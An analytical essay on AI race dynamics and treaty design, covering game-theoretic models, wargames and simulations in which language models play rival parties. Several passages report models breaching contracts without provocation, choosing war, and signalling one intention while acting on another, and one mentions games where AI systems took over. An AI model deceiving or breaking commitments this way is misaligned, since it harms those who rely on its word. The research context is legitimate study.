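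From 1990, rich members also financed a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, four members could pay a fifth party 2.8 to join and still gain, because its restraint is worth 4 to them in total. But each of the four would then get 0.8, and could get 4 by leaving. Payments therefore enlarge a coalition only if something else, such as a trade penalty, keeps the payers in it.

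Karp and Zhao instead propose an escape clause that lets a member pay a fine rather than restrain itself. Members share most of the money equally, so a member that pays gets part of its own fine back. That part is smaller in a larger coalition, which makes escaping cost more. Suppose the fine is 2.75 and members share 90% of it. With ten members, escaping costs slightly more than restraint. With nine, it costs slightly less, so every member would pay instead. Each of the ten therefore has a reason to stay, because leaving would end the others' restraint. This might suit a treaty on emissions, where one country's excess does limited harm, but it would be reckless if one racer could cause a catastrophe.

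The Montreal Protocol was also an easy case. Industry could develop substitutes for CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States far exceeded the costs. By the time the trade penalties and the fund brought in reluctant countries, the main producers already wanted an agreement. By contrast, neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a halt to frontier AI, and nobody has a substitute for the capabilities they would give up in a halt.

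MIRI's plan borrows the Montreal Protocol's combination of benefits for members and trade restrictions on outsiders. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and the founding states would bear most of the early monitoring costs. Outsiders would get no advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. A withdrawing state would first have twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. The chip ban could be stronger than any measure in the Montreal Protocol, because it would reduce an outsider's ability to race as well as its income.

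As a last resort, members would sabotage or seize an outsider's hardware. MIRI points to the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and a treaty on superintelligence might not survive one such failure.

### What happens when developers copy success

The coalition models assume that parties work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, shows which kinds of behaviour spread.

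In the model, developers race in pairs for a prize and earn a little from the market in each round. A safe developer pays a small cost in every round and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If both finish together, they share the prize.

In the main case, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds and s is 1.5. If the risk of disaster is 60%, the formulas give these average payoffs per round to the developer on the left, leaving out the small sums:

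| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers get 5,000 each over 100 rounds, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. That would be worth 150 per round, but a 60% risk of losing the prize reduces the average to 60. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe behaviour takes over the population even though everyone would earn more if all were safe.

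Individual and collective interests diverge in this way when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33% and 78% here. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. From 67% to 78%, the game is an assurance game, because a developer no longer gains by acting unsafely against a safe rival. Unsafe behaviour still spreads in that range because a safe developer gets almost nothing when it meets an unsafe one.

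More competitors make this worse. With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues model developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move, but by the time they respond, an unsafe rival is ahead and stays ahead. If the race takes a million rounds, market earnings matter more than the prize and retaliation becomes effective. By the model's formulas, retaliating developers can then displace unsafe ones once the risk is above 25%, even if nobody ever exposes unsafe work. Han and colleagues worry that developers in such a long race may be too careful, since two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones up to a risk of 50%.

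A 30% risk of disaster can be acceptable in the model because an unsafe developer loses only its own gains in a disaster. In a variant, the disaster also harms the safe rival, but the limits stay the same in a short race because the rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. Neither version counts harm to the public. If each of the two developers also lost 500 in a disaster, on the table's scale, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above about 4%, rather than 33%.

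### When punishing unsafe developers does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add to their model developers that follow safety precautions and slow down any rival they have seen ignoring them. They might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it, which also slows their own development. When the risk that unsafe development causes a disaster is between 33% and 78%, such punishment reduces unsafe development, especially if it slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot.

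Even punishment that also slows the punisher can work if it is harsh enough. Whenever it stops both developers, neither wins the prize, and punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers. The threat of mutual sabotage works in much the same way.

Punishment does harm in this model when the risk is below 33%. If it is effective and burdens the punisher little, it still suppresses unsafe development, and developers earn less than they would by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The worry is reasonable for an ordinary product whose failure would hurt mainly its maker, but it matters little for a system that could harm everyone, because the range in which taking risks is beneficial is then much smaller.

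Rewarding safe developers avoids over-regulation. A developer can help a safe rival, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, though this slows its own work. If the help adds 3 to the rival's speed and reduces its own by 1.5, developers that give rewards have the advantage over unsafe ones when the risk is above 44%, instead of only above 78%. Rewarding developers remain rare, because other safe developers accept the help and give none, but they make it easier for safe behaviour to spread. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when it is clearly high. But rewards that speed up development would be no use in a moratorium, and frontier rivals seldom share their best staff.

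*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), the third paper from this research group, tries to avoid having to estimate the risk. Before they race, two developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise holds only if both make it. The rival or an institution punishes only a developer that breaks the promise, not one that openly refuses to make it.

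When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to sign prevail, so there is no over-regulation. In the lower part of the 33% to 78% risk range, developers that sign and punish signatories that break the agreement prevail, and there is less unsafe development than with punishment alone. At higher risks, developers develop safely without making any commitment.

Refusing to sign brings no advantage in the middle range because signatories develop unsafely when competing with anyone who refuses. Safety therefore depends on a threat to be reckless. The threat is tolerable if a disaster ruins only the reckless developer, but if a disaster harms everyone, carrying out the threat adds to the danger. The model also covers only two developers at a time. A company with one rival that signs and another that refuses can't train the same AI system both carefully and carelessly.

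In the model, developers can sign an agreement and then cheat if punishment is ineffective. The same could happen with pledges that carry no legal penalties, such as the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord.

In all these simulations, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results are almost the same. If a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by concentrating on a small minority of developers.

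That fits an industry in which many small firms imitate a few large ones better than it fits frontier AI, where a handful of large developers compete with each other. A regulator that won over the most influential developers would still have to deal with any developer that didn't follow.

### Governments and their own developers

States would sign a treaty on AI, but companies do most of the work it would restrict, so a government's signature will have little effect until it can bind its own developers. MIRI expects firms to lobby their governments against joining, because less careful firms abroad could undercut them.

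China's leaders can stop a company when they want to. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation. But a treaty would need regulators to apply the same rule every day, including to companies that officials like. China's AI regulators tend to enforce rules selectively, in campaigns that follow the leadership's current priorities.

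Local governments are another weak point. Under China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Emissions of a CFC banned under the Montreal Protocol rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to the same two provinces. Emissions fell again after a crackdown. Air samples revealed that breach from abroad, but a hidden training run leaves no such trace. Local officials also have reason to protect AI companies and data centres that bring investment and prestige.

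China's civil nuclear regulators have technical expertise and work with IAEA inspectors, although they are not independent of the Communist Party. Competent regulators and access for outside inspectors may therefore be enough for an AI agreement, even if the regulators lack the independence that Western proposals often demand.

In the United States, the difficulty is more often passing a rule and keeping it in force, as the veto of SB 1047 and the revocation of President Biden's AI order showed. A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States also withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, which Karp and Zhao attribute partly to fear that meeting its target might prove extremely expensive. Other governments have good reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would last beyond the next election.

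The US government has strong powers over chip exports, but it hasn't used comparable powers to limit what American companies train at home. Negotiators could make a government's control over its developers part of the agreement. A minimum-participation clause could count a state toward the minimum only once its law allows a regulator to enter a data centre and stop a training run. Outside inspectors could then check that the regulator uses that power, including against companies the government favours.

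## Wargames in which people play the parties

In a wargame, people play the parties, and a referee or a set of rules determines the results of their decisions. Players can misjudge each other and run out of time, as real negotiators do, whereas in the models of treaties each party works out its best choice. In wargames about an AI race, small teams usually play governments and AI companies and can act partly in secret. Dice rolls determine uncertain outcomes, such as whether a research project succeeds.

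Wargames and formal models also both require an estimate of how likely a rushed AI system is to cause a disaster. In a formal model, this estimate is part of an equation, so a critic can change it and recalculate, but in a wargame the referee may decide it on the spot. A wargame's results can therefore depend on its rules as well as its players.

### One turn of "Intelligence Rising"

The game with the most published evidence is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Its usual teams are the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet and China's Tencent. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The rules differ between versions. In the version that *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players,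 describes, a turn takes about half an hour. It stands for roughly two years and goes like this:

1. The facilitator, who acts as referee, describes the state of the world, and the teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others will do. The United States might publicly restrict chip exports and secretly hack Tencent.
3. Each team divides its "AI talent", meaning its researchers, among projects. Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer.
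4. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice for the actions and the research. A 5 or a 6 is a success.
5. The facilitator tells the teams what happened and adjusts a score for global stability.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game in which a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, a team with four units has an 80% chance of completing the project. If the team moves two of those units to safety work, the chance drops to 56%.

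A team wins by safely building AGI or an equally powerful set of AI services. It also wins if it stays three points ahead of everyone else for a full turn in military power, soft power, cyber power or budget. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if a team builds its final system without enough safety work.

### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the game. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and the players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members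 tend to worry about AI risk.

The study's data are the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. Each separately listed the patterns he remembered, and the three then sorted the lists together. The study is best read as the judgement of three experienced observers, because it contains few counts and nobody ran the same game under different rules to compare the results.

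The table sets some of the patterns beside the rules that encouraged them.

| What often happened | What the rules or the facilitator contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced, and left safety until late | Safety and capability projects compete for the same talent | How much talent to give to safety |
| Governments reacted late, and stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | The designers let companies outrun governments that don't act early | Governments seldom acted early |
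| The runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing | A rival's victory ends the game | The decision to use force |
| Teams stole each other's research | Cyber power is a resource that teams can build up and use in secret | The choice of theft over other actions |
| China's government controlled its companies more easily | American attempts to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks | China's teams worked together without being told to |
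| A change of US president upset agreements | An election every two turns, which a die roll decides | How the new president behaved |

The last column has some bias too. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the games' portrayal of the Chinese government was largely a Western one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

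The facilitator can influence the story a good deal. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so the link between chip controls and war in that game came at least partly from the facilitator. In around a third of the most recent games in the study, China's military seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because of the contest over computing power. If other facilitators made similar announcements, that figure reflects their choices as much as the players'.

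The designers make modest claims for the method. They built the game mainly for teaching, and consider it useful for exploring plausible futures because players can attempt almost anything. Avin and colleagues warn that not every role-play yields new insights. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, partly for drama, and told players so after each game. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further, advising governments to assess nationalising AI companies early. That advice rests partly on games in which nationalisation worked well for China, where the facilitators had decided it would be easier.

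### How a victory rule can produce a race

A small example shows how much depends on the definition of winning. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance per turn of finishing their AI, and a coin toss settles ties. A rushed system has a 60% chance of being safe, but a team that first spends a turn on safety research always builds a safe one.

If only the team that builds a safe system wins, a team with a rushing rival should rush too. Rushing gives it a 30% chance of winning. If it spends the extra turn on safety, its rival finishes first three times out of four, and its own chance falls to 25%. If both teams win when either builds a safe system, rushing gives each a 60% chance and the extra turn raises it to 70%, so a team should take the extra turn even if its rival rushes. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this rule change would amount to lowering enmity from 1 to 0.

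The first rule creates an assurance game, in which a race is possible but not inevitable. If the rival is careful, a careful team has a 50% chance of winning and a rushing team has a 45% chance. But players who distrust each other will race, and an observer who didn't know the rule might blame their characters.

Intelligence Rising is closer to the first rule, since its slides list ways for one team to win and ways for all to lose, but no shared victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. Several teams often finish in the last turn, though, so it isn't strictly winner-takes-all. Each of these teams then rolls separately for safety, and one failure means a bad ending for everybody. If two teams finish and each has a 60% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 36%. The rules therefore also build in the danger of having several racers, although that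 danger may well be realistic.

Even when the parties had kept an agreement to wait for safe AI, the ending usually still required that final roll. The three facilitators set the odds of the roll themselves, in somewhat different ways, so these games provide no evidence of how likely loss of control is.

No team ever delayed deploying its final system because of imminent safety concerns, although in almost every game the facilitator explicitly asked whether the team wanted to wait. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well and had spoken up for safety during the game. This result is harder to attribute to ignorance or to the odds, and it fits the race models. But real leaders would have more time than the players and far more to lose. A team that waits in the last turn gives up its chance to win because the session is about to end, and a bad roll causes no real deaths.

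### When players agreed to slow down

Only a few of the 43 games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the final system jointly, and the study gives no exact number. In those games, at least one party with plenty of researchers usually broke the agreement. In more of the games, the American and Chinese teams began negotiating near the end and ran out of time before they found terms that suited both.

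Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged success most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then agreed on strong verification. Pausing before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe. Companies usually cooperated only when a government made them, through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Avin and colleagues report that in earlier games, agreements were easier to reach when players were already inclined to cooperate or saw a common threat, for instance after a major accident.

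Some players thought of cheating on their own, for example by signing a treaty and continuing the research in secret. The rules also let the facilitator ask each party privately, after a treaty, whether it would comply or try to defect, which could suggest cheating to a team that had not considered it. The study presents the link between verification and compliance as a lesson, but that link was partly built into the game, because the facilitator made defection harder if the players had put effort into verification.

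The games are also short, so a team that cheats in the last turn has no retaliation to fear. That is realistic if AGI would give its owner a lead that nobody could undo. If competition would continue after AGI, the games make treaties look more fragile than they are.

In one online game, the players' choices and the game's rules together caused a treaty to fail. By the players' accounts, the American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement under which all four teams would stop most work on capabilities. The agreement had no inspectors and didn't bind other companies, which kept working. Meanwhile, China built up so much cyber power that it was about to win by the three-point rule. To prevent this, the Americans agreed to overlook forbidden cyber research at Alphabet. Alphabet went further and openly began work on AGI, China attacked the company, and the United States responded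 with nuclear weapons.

The negotiators' agreement lacked inspectors and left some companies uncovered, mistakes that real negotiators could also make. But the American players first broke the agreement because of a scoring rule that has no counterpart outside the game. One of them later regretted giving up on cooperation so easily and would have liked a version in which everyone could win together.

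### RAND's exercises for American advisers

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put all the players on the same side. According to RAND, they act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive news of a crisis and recommend a response to the president. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour sessions, with nine different scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

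*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers the scenario closest to an AI race. In six sessions, players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Many players recommended investment and looser energy regulations to help the American companies.

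The script created the race by assuming that China was trying to build AGI, a claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. The disagreement came from the players, since they all had the same briefing. It fits the models, in which a party's choice depends on how it weighs the first-mover advantage against the shared danger. But Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side, and because nobody played China, the sessions could not show whether China would have accepted an understanding.

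*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack around the world. The players' response depended on whom they blamed. Parties to a treaty with many members would face the same difficulty of deciding who was responsible for a breach.

### A pause led by the stronger or the weaker side

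The AI Futures Project, an American research group that forecasts AI development, runs tabletop games in which people play governments, frontier laboratories and the AI safety community. Unusually, another player controls the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so these may or may not match what the developers want.

There seems to be no study of these games comparable to the one by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, but one participant has compared two sessions. In a scenario called "Plan A", the American government was unusually competent and afraid of losing control of AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The pause held, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead. The United States and its leading laboratory weren't worried about an AI takeover, China couldn't persuade them to stop, and the AI systems won easily.

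The participant attributes this to the United States having more computing power and influence. In Plan A, the United States could still expect to win the race, at some risk, if talks failed, so China welcomed almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China was the worried party, it had nothing comparable to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop.

Each scenario specified in advance which government wanted a pause. The players decided how the other side responded, but with only one session of each type, the difference between sessions could be due to individual players or luck. Another person involved thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. China also had little time, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

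Plan A is the closest thing to a test of an AI treaty among recent wargames. There appear to be no published results from any 2025 or 2026 exercise in which the players' main task was to negotiate such a treaty and then keep it. A useful exercise would run the same treaty many times and change one rule at a time, such as how long a breach stays hidden or whether the parties can win together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that wargamers already have a type of game for such comparisons, although Intelligence Rising isn't of that type.

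## Simulations in which language models play the parties

Some researchers use large language models to play the parties because they can't ask officials to play the same crisis hundreds of times with one rule changed at a time. They prompt each model with a role, such as one of two rival governments, along with its goals, the rules and the actions it can choose. A program collects the choices, works out the result and adds it to the prompts for the next round. In some designs the models can also send each other messages. The researchers repeat each run many times because a model may answer the same prompt differently.

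Researchers can run many of these simulations because they need no human players. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games. Researchers can also change one condition and hold the rest fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. And they can have the models write down reasons before acting, whereas observers usually have to guess at a human player's motives. Chupilkin warns against treating these reasons as a view into a mind, since they are text that a model produces on request. The written reasons still show which arguments come up under which rules.

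### One rule changed at a time

In Chupilkin's game, an agent either attacks or does nothing in each period, and the payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. The first attack ends the game, so nobody can retaliate. Restraint in this game resembles keeping an AI agreement in which any breach gives the cheater a lead that the other side cannot undo.

A game lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents didn't know how many there would be. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time, by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the agents post public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times against copies of itself. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war, with each model's figures calculated from Chupilkin's totals.

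| Model | Basic game | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

Announcing when the game would end had the largest effect. Every game then ended in war, three-quarters of them in the first period. The models often reasoned backwards from period 10, when both agents would attack because there was no future to protect. That left nothing to protect in period 9 either, and so on back to the start. This is the textbook argument, which presumably appears many times in the models' training data, so the result may reflect recall as much as judgement. But it matches the worry that parties will cheat when they know when a race will end.

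Adding a third agent made war more likely partly because three agents have three chances to start one. But each agent was also more likely to attack. By Chupilkin's counts, 49% of agents did so in the two-player games and 62% in the three-player games. Some reasoned that even if one rival could be trusted, the other might strike first.

Chupilkin thinks messages reduced war by letting the agents signal their intentions and build trust, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. An agent posts its first message together with its first action, and the other agent sees the message only in the next period. All but one of the wars began in the first period, both with messages and without them, so the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message from the other. The prospect of a conversation, or just the mention of one in the prompt, must have made the agents more peaceful.

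The choice of model mattered more than any of these changes. In the basic game, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were 95 points apart, while the changes moved the average by 16 to 35 points. Without Sonnet, the basic game's average would have been 87% instead of 65%. The direction of each effect is more informative than its size, because no model became more peaceful with a third agent or a known end, and none became more warlike with messages.

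### Promises that bind nobody

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studies agents that read each other's non-binding, one-sentence messages before they act. Four small open models played 19,200 ten-round matches of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, an assurance game, and Harmony, in which cooperation is best whatever the other side does. The prompts presented these games in six settings, including business and international relations.

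Agents changed their action from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game.

This is limited evidence for diplomacy, because the messages partly worked by correcting erratic play, a fault that governments don't have. Without messages, 92% of the agents played by the model Qwen and 83% of those played by Granite switched actions in every round. Many did this even in Harmony, where switching away from cooperation can only lose points. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, were steadier without messages and changed much less when messages were added. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play less steady. The evidence is also limited because Lorè and colleagues measure whether an agent sticks to one action, not whether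 it does what it said it would do.

*GT-HarmBench* tests language models on 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister has to choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and faster deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides. They chose the best combined outcome for the two sides 61% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas. The tests also showed that promises can do harm in a game of chicken.

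Six of the models then played with additions to the prompt that described messages, contracts, penalties, payments or a mediator. The mediator, a trusted third party that privately recommends an action to each side, raised the share of jointly best choices the most, by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts increased the share of head-on collisions from 6% to 38%, and messages increased it to 26%. Models often drove straight on when they expected the other driver to swerve.

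In a game of chicken, pressing ahead is the correct response to the payoffs if the other side is expected to yield, so joint restraint isn't stable. But if both sides expect the other to yield, both lose. The mediator avoids this by giving each side a message consistent with the one it gives the other. Rival governments would first have to find a mediator they both trusted, whereas in the simulation the prompt supplied one.

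### Contracts that models break

A promise of restraint matters only if the parties keep it when they could gain by breaking it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested this with contracts between a customer and a supplier, such as a caterer. They used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than the models in most of these studies.

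The models signed a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. They didn't include clauses for problems, such as a delivery that fell short, unless the prompt suggested it. A treaty without such clauses would leave the parties with no agreed response to an accident.

Sajja and colleagues tested compliance separately in 4,860 games, using 180 ready-made contracts that each lasted eleven weeks. The models played against programs that followed fixed rules. Against one kind of program, which kept the contract as long as the model did, the models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, usually withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived.

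The supplier had nothing left to withhold at the last payment, which explains the breaches better than poor monitoring or difficulty does. Both sides could see every payment and delivery, and the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. The models were much stricter about breaches by others. When the opponent cheated first, they stopped complying too in roughly nine out of ten games or more.

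The models were at first instructed only to get as much as possible for themselves. Sajja and colleagues then either added an instruction not to break the contract first or told the models that the parties would deal with each other again. Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games, though the models also earned less. The effect of telling the models about future dealings fits the theory of repeated games. But both results show that adding a few words to the prompt can make models that often break contracts keep them in most games.

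Supplier contracts differ greatly from a treaty on AI. Nobody in these games risks a catastrophe, and the victim of a breach loses one payment or delivery. The useful lesson is that if each side gives up something in stages, neither should be able to collect everything it wants before its own last obligation falls due.

### Simulated crises and an AI race

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises that unfold over several turns. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, report that Payne's models signalled one thing and did another, reasoned about what their adversary believed and assessed their own strategic abilities. A model that can do this in a crisis could presumably also sign a treaty it did not mean to keep. Payne's simulations don't test that, because they involve escalation rather than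 an agreement to slow AI development.

A small proof of concept, loosely modelled on Payne's design, simulates the AI race itself. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that built it, and compete for computing power, money and influence in yearly turns. The United States and China are also in the simulation, but no model negotiates for them. Their resources grow according to a rule, and a panel of models adjusts their values once a year. Each turn, a company chooses up to two of seven actions, which include buying computing power, lobbying its government and damaging a rival's reputation, but not signing an agreement.

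In several dozen runs, each covering three simulated years, more messaging between companies was associated with more cooperation and a higher score for general prosperity. A breakthrough in safety research encouraged openness, and partial nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources. The designers describe these results as preliminary and draw no conclusions about the long run.

The companies in the simulation always told each other the truth about their actions, and a panel of models read each company's reasoning and could send back its plans before it acted. The simulation therefore left out the main difficulty of an AI agreement, which is that a company could train a model in secret while promising restraint. The designers want to add deception and hidden information next, which would make the result about messages much more interesting.

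The scoring also influenced the companies' behaviour, much as the victory rules do in the wargame Intelligence Rising. When the designers gave more weight to resources, the models bought computing power and invested. When they gave more weight to a score for "alignment", the models behaved more honestly and showed more restraint in the race for computing power. Other models awarded the alignment score, so the players were partly learning behaviour that those models rated highly.

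### How much depends on the wording

Prompts can push models towards conflict even when the rules of the game stay the same. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight frontier models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level.

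Adding explicit payoffs to the stories in the *GT-HarmBench* prompts lowered the share of jointly best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When the prompts gave only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Chupilkin's prompt is similarly bare, with no countries, casualties or history, which may partly explain his high rates of war.

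A role can have the opposite effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had models play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios about environmental policy. The payoffs favour pollution in 12 of the scenarios, including one in which a trade embargo makes clean production impossible and polluting production seven times as profitable as usual.

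When the prompt described each role's identity and motives, the four players almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even if the prompt also included the complete payoff table. With the table but no descriptions, the larger Qwen model reached that outcome in 90% of runs and the smaller one in 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models never did. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the descriptions and found that the same scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average.

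The experiment used small models, and larger ones may respond more to incentives. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate a treaty. If the prompt describes one party as a responsible government that cares about safety, the treaty may hold because of that description, and the payoffs, inspections and penalties that the researcher meant to test may have no influence. Researchers can check for this by swapping or removing the descriptions and seeing whether the treaty still holds.

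The two effects are compatible. A prompt written like a game theory exercise tends to produce the textbook answer, while one written like a story tends to produce the behaviour expected of the character. Real governments behave somewhere in between, and nobody knows which wording produces behaviour closest to theirs.

Models also behave differently when given identical wording. In the prisoner's dilemmas of *GT-HarmBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the jointly best action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. Whether arms control looks easy or hopeless in a simulation could therefore depend on which model the researcher used. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

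### Whether models predict what governments do

A simulation could predict what governments would do only if the models made roughly the same choices as people in government. Comparing models with human players is a first step toward testing this. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how national-security experts and language models played a wargame and found differences. Those models are now several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

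In a newer study, Solopova and colleagues compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of graduate students. The students had played through four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one over Greenland and the Arctic. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models received the same background material and lists.

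In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Each list of actions had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The models therefore did little better than chance in the second round.

The design may explain part of the drop. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again. With the prompt that Solopova and colleagues print, a model has to decide both rounds for all the countries in a single answer, so it had no results to react to and was playing against itself.

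The students are also an uncertain standard for judging the models. Two groups of students given the same role might disagree with each other nearly as often as they disagree with a model. Neither group would have a minister's information or answer to voters or a party leadership. Even perfect agreement between models and students would show only that models can imitate students in a classroom exercise.

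All six models justified their choices mostly by stability, cooperation and economic interest, and rarely argued openly from power or hostility. A simulation that uses such models may therefore underestimate how aggressively a hawkish government would act. But GPT-5 attacked in almost every one of Chupilkin's basic games, so this restraint may disappear under a different prompt.

On this evidence, simulations with language models can't yet predict whether the United States or China would keep an AI agreement, but they can help negotiators find flaws in a draft. If the simulated parties repeatedly cheat just before the last inspection, negotiators should review that date, because a human official might notice the same opportunity.

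### Models as advisers

Whether models resemble people matters less if governments ask them for advice, because the models' own behaviour then becomes part of the situation and tests of models are direct evidence of it. Solopova and colleagues' prompt is close to this use because it casts the model as an analyst at a think tank. The weapons scenario in *GT-HarmBench* is also close, as it presents the minister's problem in the first person and asks for a choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration.

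Two ministers with the same problem could get opposite advice because their governments had bought different models. Pairs of different models also did worse than a model paired with itself, by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. A government advised to show restraint would need to consider what advice its rival was getting.

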